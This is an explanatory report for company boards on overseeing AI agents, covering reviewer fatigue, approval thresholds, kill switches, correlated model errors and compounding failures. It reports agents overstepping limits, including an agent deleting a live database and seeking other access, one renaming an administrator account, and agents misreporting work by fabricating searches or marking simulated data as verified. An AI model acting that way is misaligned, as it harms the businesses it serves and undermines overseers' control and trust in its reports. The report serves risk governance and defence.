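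The volunteers with the clearest display also refused 14% of the legitimate requests, while those with the ordinary prompt refused 8%. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. But if the manufacturer's reviewers refused 14% of 10,000 good invoices a day, they would hold up 1,400 payments.

Some evidence favours having a person review every action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, compared with 53.9% for people who reviewed only the actions a model had flagged and about 40% for people who set rules in advance.

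The model had picked out all seven, so every failure in that group happened because a person approved something the model had sent for review. The standing rules failed in a similar way. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. A day of 18 prompts is also too short to test how people behave after hundreds.

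Longer records suggest that people do approve agents' work more readily over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked reviewers of agent-written code changes and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The rise alone doesn't show that the reviewers made worse decisions, because they may have correctly learned that the agents were reliable.

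Knowing the dangers does not seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one kind of agent action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who reported knowing of none. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review the remaining requests less closely. The data are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but the survey casts doubt on a company's plan to let an agent do more and watch the rest more carefully.

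Besides tiredness, reviewers are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which affects even experts who are trying hard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A reviewer who opens an invoice that the agent has already marked "matched" is in a similar position.

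The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction took extra work. The same could happen in an accounts department, where approving an invoice usually takes one click but disputing it takes a phone call.

### Pause points, or limits and monitoring

Sharma argues in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, that boards should deliberately slow their agents down with "legible friction", defined pause points where a high-stakes action needs a person's authorisation. The argument is partly about responsibility, because a company that cannot explain how it reached a decision cannot defend it. Jonathan Knight of Board Intelligence, a firm that sells software to boards, goes further and wants human review at every stage (quoted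 in Patel, 2026, *What does agentic AI mean for boards?*).

Anthropic argues against rules that make people approve every action, because such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather people be able to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but other evidence supports its point. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent had automatic approval. Some users choose automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session, so a company that asks for too many approvals may lead users to turn them off.

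Sharma and Anthropic disagree less than it seems, since Sharma wants pauses only for high-stakes actions and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They differ mainly on how much protection a person's approval gives. For routine requests, the experiments mostly support Anthropic.

These studies provide less evidence about rare and important decisions, because none of them tested a well-prepared reviewer who would be accountable for the result. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, so people do engage with some questions more than others, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Making prompts rare is not enough on its own, since the paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

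Whether a pause is worth having depends on the value at stake and how much of it the company could get back. A review pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* is the loss the company could not reverse, and *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay. With 20 wrong payments in 10,000, *p* is 0.2%. Suppose a review again costs $5 and the reviewer catches 45% of errors, as people did with the ordinary prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The review is worthwhile only when *L* is above about $5,600. If better information raises the catch rate to 76%, that threshold falls to about $3,300. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it is over $18,000. If the company can usually recover 90% of a wrong payment, the payment has to be ten times as large before the review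 is worthwhile.

Prior approval is therefore most useful for high-stakes actions that are hard to reverse, such as a first payment to a new bank account or the deletion of a live database. In many uses, these actions are rare enough for a person to review each one carefully. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, though the share will be much higher for an agent that makes payments.

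Limits and sampling are better for small actions the company can undo, such as a ledger entry. The company can also reverse a large transfer between its own accounts, so the transfer can go ahead if someone checks it the same day. No single email to a supplier justifies a review, but the company can't take back 10,000 wrong ones, so it needs to cap how many the agent may send in an hour.

A delay like Railway's 48-hour wait can sometimes replace an approval, because it gives people time to object without requiring them to answer a prompt. The manufacturer could delay payments to new accounts in the same way.

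Pauses work badly when waiting is dangerous. S-RM, whose head of UK cyber incident response also appears in Patel's article, uses agents in its security centre because some attacks move too fast for a person to respond first. In those cases the company has to set limits in advance, for example by letting the agent disconnect a laptop but not shut down a factory.

### The decisions a board reserves for people

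A board cannot approve each step an agent takes, but it can decide which kinds of decision stay with people. Chatterjee, writing for INFORMS, wants senior leaders, not the teams that build the agents, to define these in business terms. The Australian director Amanda Rischbieth takes a stricter view, saying that with proper oversight AI provides "decision support, not decision rights" (quoted in Garaca Djurdjevic, 2025, *Decoding agentic AI for time-poor directors*). But an agent that pays invoices already has some decision rights, so the board has to decide which ones to give it.

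The manufacturer's board might reserve four kinds of decision for people:

- the first payment to a new or changed bank account
- any payment above $250,000
- the permanent deletion of business records
- any change to an agent's own permissions or limits

Management can add its own lower thresholds. Engineers then have to build the list into the agent's permissions, because a written rule did not stop the agent at PocketOS.

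The board should also approve any move from prior approval to supervision, at least for decisions that could seriously hurt the company. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) says the move should be intentional and based on risk, and that management should be able to show that the new arrangement works in practice. A proposal to the board should therefore name the decisions that will no longer need approval, the limits that will replace approval, and the manager who will supervise.

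It should also include evidence of how well the existing approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a request, and whether they notice errors that the company plants and blocks before they do harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends removing output targets for reviewers and not letting people approve work they benefit from. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the approvals provide little protection, so the company loses little by ending them. But it should put the new limits in place first, because it has little protection now.

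An agent can also gain autonomy without anyone proposing it. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It planned to do the same for large companies after notifying their administrators, who can lock the setting for the whole organisation. Employees can also make the change themselves, and 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking before it runs commands. A board that wants the final say over these changes needs management to lock the settings and to treat a vendor's new default as a request for more delegated authority.

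## Speed and scale: how much can go wrong before someone stops it

Once an agent pays most invoices without approval, some wrong payments will get through, and their cost depends largely on how long the fault lasts. Exposure time is the time from an agent's first wrong action until a person or an automatic control stops the agent. It is one of four factors in the expected loss:

expected loss = actions per day × share wrong × average loss per wrong action × exposure time in days

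Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays 10,000 invoices every day, including weekends, averaging $2,000 each. Suppose also that an error in the supplier database makes it pay 1% of them wrongly, and the company recovers none of the money.

10,000 × 1% × $2,000 × 1 day = $200,000

| What brings the fault to light | Exposure time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic alarm | 1 hour | About $8,300 |
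| A review of the day's payments | 1 day | $200,000 |
| The month-end bank reconciliation | 30 days | $6 million |
| A quarterly board meeting | 90 days | $18 million |

A board therefore cannot catch such a fault in time. Even an emergency call takes hours to arrange, and the directors on it would know less about the agent than the people already working on the problem. The board has to act earlier. It can decide how much it is willing to lose to a single fault, approve limits that keep losses below that amount, and have management show that it can stop the agent in time.

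Suppose the manufacturer's board will accept a loss of $50,000 from one fault. If 1% of payments are wrong, staff have six hours to stop the agent, which is feasible if someone is on duty. But if an attacker has changed every supplier's bank details, all the payments are wrong and the loss reaches $50,000 in under four minutes. Only an automatic limit can reliably act that fast. Sanatkumar warns boards that traditional controls may be too slow when agents fail.

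Exposure time includes the time it takes to notice a fault, decide what to do, and make the stop take effect. A better off switch shortens only the last of these. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops models on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The manufacturer's 1% fault would cost about $80 in 35 seconds. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports a 2.5-hour delay when an agent reached the internet from a training environment. The same fault would cost the manufacturer about $21,000 in that time.

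The formula is less reliable for attacks, because an attacker can increase several factors at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve use a similar formula in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and reach. They point out that an attack can induce wrong actions, hide them from the people who might reverse them, and open up more systems. In their simulation, the expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the three factors' averages. Their numbers are only illustrative, but a company that estimates each factor from quiet periods will probably underestimate its losses from fraud.

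### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a software fault that its staff could see but did not know how to stop. The software was not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

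Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved that counter to another part of the software in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg.

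On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

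When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending orders to the market after filling the customers' requests. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight's monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

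Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg then started on those too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Its loss on these positions averaged about $10 million for each minute of exposure.

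The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss, as could monitoring that included the emails. It also criticised Knight's review of its controls. Compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router.

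Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send wrong orders for different reasons. Five months later its chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule on market access. The SEC held that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first under the rule.

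Much of this could happen at a company that uses AI agents. The manufacturer could also have a spending limit that no system enforces, warnings in an inbox nobody reads, and engineers who try to repair an agent while it is still making payments. Knight had 89 minutes between its first warning and the market's opening to prevent the loss, about twice as long as it then took to stop it.

But an agent's mistakes may be harder to see than Knight's. Power Peg repeated one error so often that Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading in 37 stocks. With the 1% fault, the invoice agent makes 9,900 correct payments a day, and the 100 wrong ones may look much like them.

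Agents can also be harder to stop. Disconnecting Knight's router would have cut Power Peg off from the market, but an agent that loses access may look for another way in, as the agent at PocketOS did. The company may therefore have to stop the agent and its subagents and cancel the agent's credentials.

Most agents could not lose money nearly as fast as Knight did. A customer service agent would have to issue 200,000 wrong refunds of $50 a minute to match that rate.

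### When many agents fail together

Companies also run many agents at once. Suppose the manufacturer and its subsidiaries have 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, ten will fail each day. The company might see about ten failures every day, or none for months and then 1,000 in one morning.

The second pattern is an extreme case of correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, an instruction or a data source. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if agents fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For *N* agents that each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the share that fails is

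*p*(1 − *p*)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]

The standard deviation of the number of failures is *N* times the square root of the variance, and it describes how far the number on a typical day is from the average.

| Correlation | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | What the company would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 10 | About 3 | Between 4 and 16 failures on most days |
| ρ = 0.1 | 10 | About 32 | Typically many quiet days and a few with 100 failures or more |
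| ρ = 1 | 10 | About 99 | No failures on 99 days in 100, and 1,000 on the other |

If each failure costs $20,000, the expected loss is $200,000 a day in every row. But a company with ρ = 1 loses $20 million on its one bad day. It has a 40% chance of getting through 90 days without a failure, so its board could learn very little from a quarterly report that shows no failures.

Adding agents does not solve this, because the ρ term in the formula stays the same as *N* grows and only the part divided by *N* shrinks towards zero. With ρ = 0.1, the share of 1,000 agents that fails varies about as much as it would with ten independent agents.

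In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 share-trading scenarios. They looked at the part of each model's decisions that the gap between the share's price and its true value could not explain. Averaging across models, however many were used, could remove only about half of the variance in that part.

Correlation can also help, because agents can be right together. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed true values more closely as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When all the agents read the same misleading commentary, the effect reversed, and with only AI agents trading, the pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The manufacturer's agents might all read one supplier database, which benefits them all if it is accurate and leaves the company with only one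 database to protect. But if someone corrupts it, every agent that relies on it may pay the wrong account.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Agents that run on the same model have strongly correlated errors. In forecasting tests on four model families, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model. Ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

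Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same supplier agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when their suppliers and designs differed.

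Newer studies support this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 suppliers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. This result is based on only 17 problems, but it suggests that a company could measure ρ correctly and still underestimate the chance of all its models failing at once.

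These studies mostly test models on questions, but a company's agents do different jobs with different tools, so their failures may be much less correlated. An agent that schedules lorries won't necessarily fail on the same day as one that pays invoices. For many copies of one agent, though, ρ = 0.1 looks too low.

#### Depending on one supplier

Using models from a second supplier gives only modest protection against shared mistakes. In multiple-choice tests by Kim and colleagues, sharing a supplier raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only two to seven percentage points. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect from sharing a supplier, but they did find that more capable models behaved more alike, whoever made them.

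The better reason to have a second supplier is that the first might become unavailable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of how insurers could cover AI agents, warns that many businesses depend on a handful of model suppliers, and that withdrawing a popular model would change the risks of all its users at once. It adds that suppliers offer several model families that fail in different ways, so a company can get some variety from a single supplier. That would not help if the supplier's whole service went down. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about cloud companies, and two model suppliers may well use the same one.

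Governments may also order shutdowns. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes several bills in the US Congress, including the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, which would require developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that risk causing catastrophic damage. If it passed, the manufacturer could lose its invoice agent because of something the same model did elsewhere.

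It makes more sense to prepare a fallback for the few agents whose absence would quickly hurt the company than to keep every agent ready to run on two models, which would roughly double the testing and introduce a second set of faults. The fallback could be another model, older software or a team of clerks.

#### Using one model to check another

Companies often have a second model check an agent's work. If the agent accepts a share *p*₁ of wrong invoices and the checker accepts a share *p*₂, the share that both accept is

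*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

This formula comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), in which 15 models judged true and false claims. In one version of the test, errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

Suppose the agent and the checker each accept 10% of wrong invoices. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same wrong invoice 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. An equally accurate checker from another model family lowers it to 3.3%, while a checker from the same family that accepts only 5% of wrong invoices lowers it to 2.9%. In this example, the company gains more from a more accurate checker than from one from a different family. This is consistent with Gorbett and colleagues'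 finding that pairing different families made almost no consistent difference to the share of false claims that both models accepted.

Unanimous approval by several AI models is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The models were judging how two sentences relate, which people also dispute, so a panel should do better at checking invoices.

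AI checkers can still be worth using. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. The manufacturer can test its own checker by planting wrong invoices. It can also give the checker different evidence from the agent's. If the agent works from the invoice and the supplier's emails, a simple program that compares the bank account with a list verified by phone will not make the same mistakes, provided the agent cannot edit the list.

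### Automatic limits

A spending cap stops an agent once it has spent a set amount, and works best when it covers a short period. Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent pay everything twice. A cap of $25 million a day would stop it only after $12.5 million of duplicate payments, while a cap of $1.25 million an hour would stop it after roughly $625,000. Neither cap would catch the 1% fault, because total spending would stay normal.

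A rate limit restricts the number of actions in a given time. The agent makes about seven payments a minute, so a limit of 15 a minute would leave room for busy periods. At that limit, the company would lose about $30,000 a minute if every payment were wrong. Without the limit, a fault could make the agent work much faster than usual, as happened with Power Peg.

Checking outputs against inputs is often more precise. The payment system could refuse any payment that does not match an unpaid invoice. This would block the first duplicate but still allow a rush of payments at the end of the month. Knight's router had no such check.

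Other limits respond to unusual patterns. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that waits for a person, and a "pattern breaker" that interrupts persistent loops. A pattern breaker would have suited the agent in Mandiant's case that kept trying to correct one ledger value. Hemingway also recommends that controls "fail closed", meaning the agent stops if the control breaks. OpenAI says it built Control Room this way.

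Staged rollout limits the damage from a change, such as a new model or a revised instruction. The manufacturer could send 1% of its invoices, or 100 a day, to the new version and have people check every payment. If the new version gets 1% wrong, there is a 95% chance that it will make at least one wrong payment within three days. The expected loss over those days is at most $6,000, compared with $600,000 if the company had switched everything over. The old version, with its usual error rate of 0.2%, would also make at least one error in 45% of such trials, so a company that found one error would need to investigate it or extend the trial before concluding that the new version is worse.

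A rollout also has to expose the new version to real work. Knight installed its code over several days, but the orders that would use it did not arrive until 1 August.

A limit that takes effect only after an irreversible action is too late. PocketOS's agent deleted the live database in nine seconds, so even a system that takes effect within 35 seconds of a decision would not have saved it. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in general, if review cannot intercept an irreversible action, no amount of monitoring or recovery work can make up for failing to prevent it. For such actions, the company has to withhold the permission or build in a delay.

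### Stopping an agent, and what that costs

A shutdown can be narrow or broad. The manufacturer could remove the agent's permission to pay but let it keep matching invoices, stop the agent completely, or stop every agent that uses the same model. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that broader shutdowns cause more disruption. It advises looking for the least disruptive one that will end the incident, and knowing who controls it and how to reach them. If the agent runs inside a vendor's software, that person may work for the vendor.

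After the company stops the invoice agent, another 10,000 invoices still arrive each day. If it has kept six reviewers who can each process 100 a day by hand, the backlog grows by 9,400 a day. Suppliers are then paid late, and some may stop delivering.

Suppose stopping a payment agent for one day costs $30,000 in overtime and late fees, but saves $200,000 if the agent has a fault affecting 1% of payments. Stopping it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 15%. If the suspected fault affects every payment, the chance only needs to be above 0.15%. Staff should therefore be allowed to stop the agent on fairly weak evidence, without first finding out what is wrong with it. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

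Stopping an agent can itself cause harm if the agent runs a critical service. If a bank stops an agent that screens card payments for fraud, it must either refuse customers' payments or let fraud through. A hospital that stops an agent handling urgent referrals could delay treatment. In these cases, a control that automatically stops the agent when something goes wrong may do more harm than the fault, so the company has to decide in advance what will replace the agent. McEachran also advises companies to plan for a shutdown. A board should know which agents the company cannot safely switch off, and should be reluctant to approve one that has no fallback.

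Stopping an agent suddenly can leave work half done. If the agent has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid, it may pay again when it restarts. The company therefore needs to reconcile the bank's records with its own before it turns the agent back on.

Companies can find many of these problems through drills. In the INFORMS article, Chatterjee warns of kill switches that exist on paper but nobody has used under realistic conditions, and recommends drills that measure how long a stop takes. The manufacturer could plant a batch of wrong invoices, block the resulting payments at the bank, and time how long staff take to notice the errors, decide to act and stop the agent. It should then confirm with the bank that no more payment instructions are arriving, because a dashboard may show an agent as stopped while one of its subagents is still running.

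### When speed helps

Speed is dangerous mainly when an agent acts faster than the company can detect and stop its mistakes. If an agent works 100 times as fast as a clerk, but the company stops its mistakes 100 times as fast, the expected loss from each mistake is the same as for the clerk.

Some defensive work depends on this speed, including the cyber defence at S-RM that Patel describes. If an intruder is copying customer records from a laptop, an agent that disconnects it in seconds gives the intruder less time to copy them. The agent can disconnect the wrong laptop, but the company can reconnect it, and a cap on disconnections per hour would prevent a false alarm from shutting down a whole office.

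Automated checks can also examine every payment, whereas people can only check a sample. Software can compare all of the manufacturer's invoices with the supplier list as the agent works, and might stop the 1% fault after the first few wrong payments. Reviewers could then spend their time on the cases the software cannot judge.

The company can also correct agents faster than it can correct people. If 100 clerks have misunderstood a tax rule, the company has to retrain them, and some will probably still get it wrong. If 1,000 agents share a faulty instruction, an engineer can correct it for all of them at once. A mistake in the correction would reach all 1,000 just as quickly, so the company should first try it on a few.

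## How small failures compound

The faults in the last section caused large losses because one agent repeated them or many agents shared them. A single small mistake can also cause large losses if it compounds, meaning that later steps or other agents reuse it until it grows into a large failure. Suppose the manufacturer has an agent close the month's accounts. The agent collects figures from the warehouse, the bank and the subsidiaries, reconciles them, posts corrections and prepares a report for the company's lenders. If it misreads an exchange rate early on, every figure it converts afterwards will be wrong, even if it does everything else correctly.

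How much small failures compound depends on how many steps rely on one another. The invoice agent is less exposed because its 10,000 invoices a day are mostly separate short tasks, and a slip on one rarely affects the next. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, makes the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

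### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task has *N* steps, all of them necessary, and each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before it. The chance that the whole task succeeds is

*p*ᴺ

| Success rate of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
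| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

A manager who tests an agent on ten-step tasks and sees it succeed nine times in ten might reasonably approve it. At the same error rate per step, the agent would fail almost two thirds of its 100-step tasks. To succeed at 95% of them, it could make only about one error in every 1,950 steps.

The formula is a baseline, and real agents do better or worse than it predicts. It assumes that any error ruins the result, although some errors are harmless, and that the agent never corrects itself. Both assumptions make it too pessimistic. It also assumes that errors are independent, which can make it too optimistic.

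There is good evidence that an agent is more likely to make an error after it has already made one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November 2026 study from Villanova University, collects some of this evidence. One coding agent eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once an edit had failed. Part of that gap may arise because hard edits are more likely to fail the first time. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which the study also cites, avoids most of this problem because the researchers decided where the errors went. They gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, then put wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. The models' later accuracy fell, and the difficulty of the task cannot explain the drop.

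### What recovery changes

The Villanova study also describes a simple model of an agent that can recover. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that has not yet done lasting harm) or failed for good. Three rates move it from one state to another:

- *q* is the chance, at each step, that a clean run picks up an error
- *r* is the chance that a contaminated run gets rid of its error
- *b* is the chance that the error causes a failure nobody can undo

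The study's illustrative values are *q* = 3% and *b* = 5%. In the month-end job, *q* would be the chance of recording a wrong figure, and *b* the chance that the agent then uses it in something final, such as the report it sends to the lenders. If *C* is the chance that the run is clean and *X* the chance that it is contaminated, then after one more step

new *C* = 0.97*C* + *rX*

new *X* = 0.03*C* + (0.95 − *r*)*X*

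Every run starts clean. After one step, 97% are clean and 3% are contaminated. If *r* is 25%, then after two steps 94.8% are clean, 5.0% are contaminated and 0.15% have failed. Repeating the calculation gives the share of runs that have not failed after more steps.

| | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 95% | 43% | 11% |
| No recovery, half as many errors | 97% | 64% | 31% |
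| 25% chance of recovery at each step | 97% | 81% | 64% |

Halving the agent's errors and giving it a way to recover help about equally over ten steps, but recovery helps far more over 100. If an agent cannot recover, any error will make it fail if the run is long enough, whereas an agent with a 25% chance of recovery corrects five out of six errors before they do lasting harm (*r* divided by *r* + *b*). Without recovery, the agent would have to make errors less than a fifth as often to reach 64%.

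In the first row, 11% of runs have not failed after 100 steps, but more than half of those runs still contain an error.

These values are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own. The result also depends on *b* being small. At PocketOS, the agent's wrong command took effect almost at once, so there was no contaminated stage to recover from. Recovery helps most when an error sits in a draft, a plan or a ledger for a while before the agent acts on it.

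### Errors that nobody removes

The Villanova study retells a published test run in which an agent never recovered from its mistakes. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company's chat system as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

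No tool crashed and no error message appeared. The agent had evidence on screen that it had written to the wrong person, but it never went back to check. Restarting the agent would not have repaired the damage, because the wrong name was now in the company's directory, where other people and agents would look for Turner.

To find out how common this pattern is, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In most runs, the systems were trying to answer research questions that required web searches and calculations. For each run, the study identified the earliest error that led to the final failure and traced what happened to it.

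The errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before they became visible was two thirds of the run's length. In 42% of runs, the first error was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, for example by reporting a search it had never done.

In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, assigned to verify the distances to some gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

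Noticing a problem did not help much. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, and agents responded in about a third of those runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it, and reached the same result another way.

The study's most important limit is that it includes only failures. If an agent notices contrary evidence and corrects itself, the run will often succeed, and the study would exclude it. The 88% is therefore closer to a description of failed runs, and does not estimate how often agents ignore warnings overall.

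The runs also come from collections published in 2025, so the agents are older than the ones those companies use now. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude, read and labelled all the runs, and no person has yet checked a sample. In 59% of the 88 runs that also had a human label, Claude placed the start of the trouble within one step of that label, though the human labellers were looking for something slightly different, the step that decided the outcome. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system, whereas a company's agents make such changes all day.

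Some of the failures began outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the source material, the model supplier's content filter crashed the lead agent. In nearly all of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A company that investigated only its agents' decisions would blame the wrong component.

The broad pattern is still credible because an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs, cited in the study, also found that the first error tended to come early and the symptoms late. For an investigator at the manufacturer, the step where the accounts visibly went wrong is therefore a poor guide to where the mistake was made.

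### Does reliability fall faster than the baseline?

If one error makes the next more likely, long tasks should fail more often than *p*ᴺ predicts. Two 2026 studies report that they do, but neither is conclusive.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps, in 10,664 runs. The right answer to each task came from a program, so nobody had to judge the results. The baseline's shape fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, which contradicts the baseline's assumption of a constant *p*.

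If *p*, the chance of success at each step, were constant, the success rate at 16 steps would be the square of the rate at 8. The clearest departure from this pattern came in a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to find where each link led.

| Model | Success at 8 steps | Baseline prediction for 16 steps | Success at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
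| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |

The drop for Qwen is too large to be chance, even though each published percentage appears to come from only about 15 attempts. But these are old models, and following a chain is very different from closing the accounts. The paper's projections for real work are best ignored, because Mittal reports an average success rate of 61% per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, when 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

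Companies often shorten the text an agent carries from step to step, because model providers charge by length. When Mittal did this in an experiment, success fell faster as tasks got longer. A company that shortens this text to save money should retest its agents on long tasks.

The second study is larger and uses more realistic tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than the baseline predicts, and illustrates this with two of the weaker models. One succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. If tasks in the third group are four times as long as the shortest, the baseline predicts 33% success, but the model succeeded on 22%.

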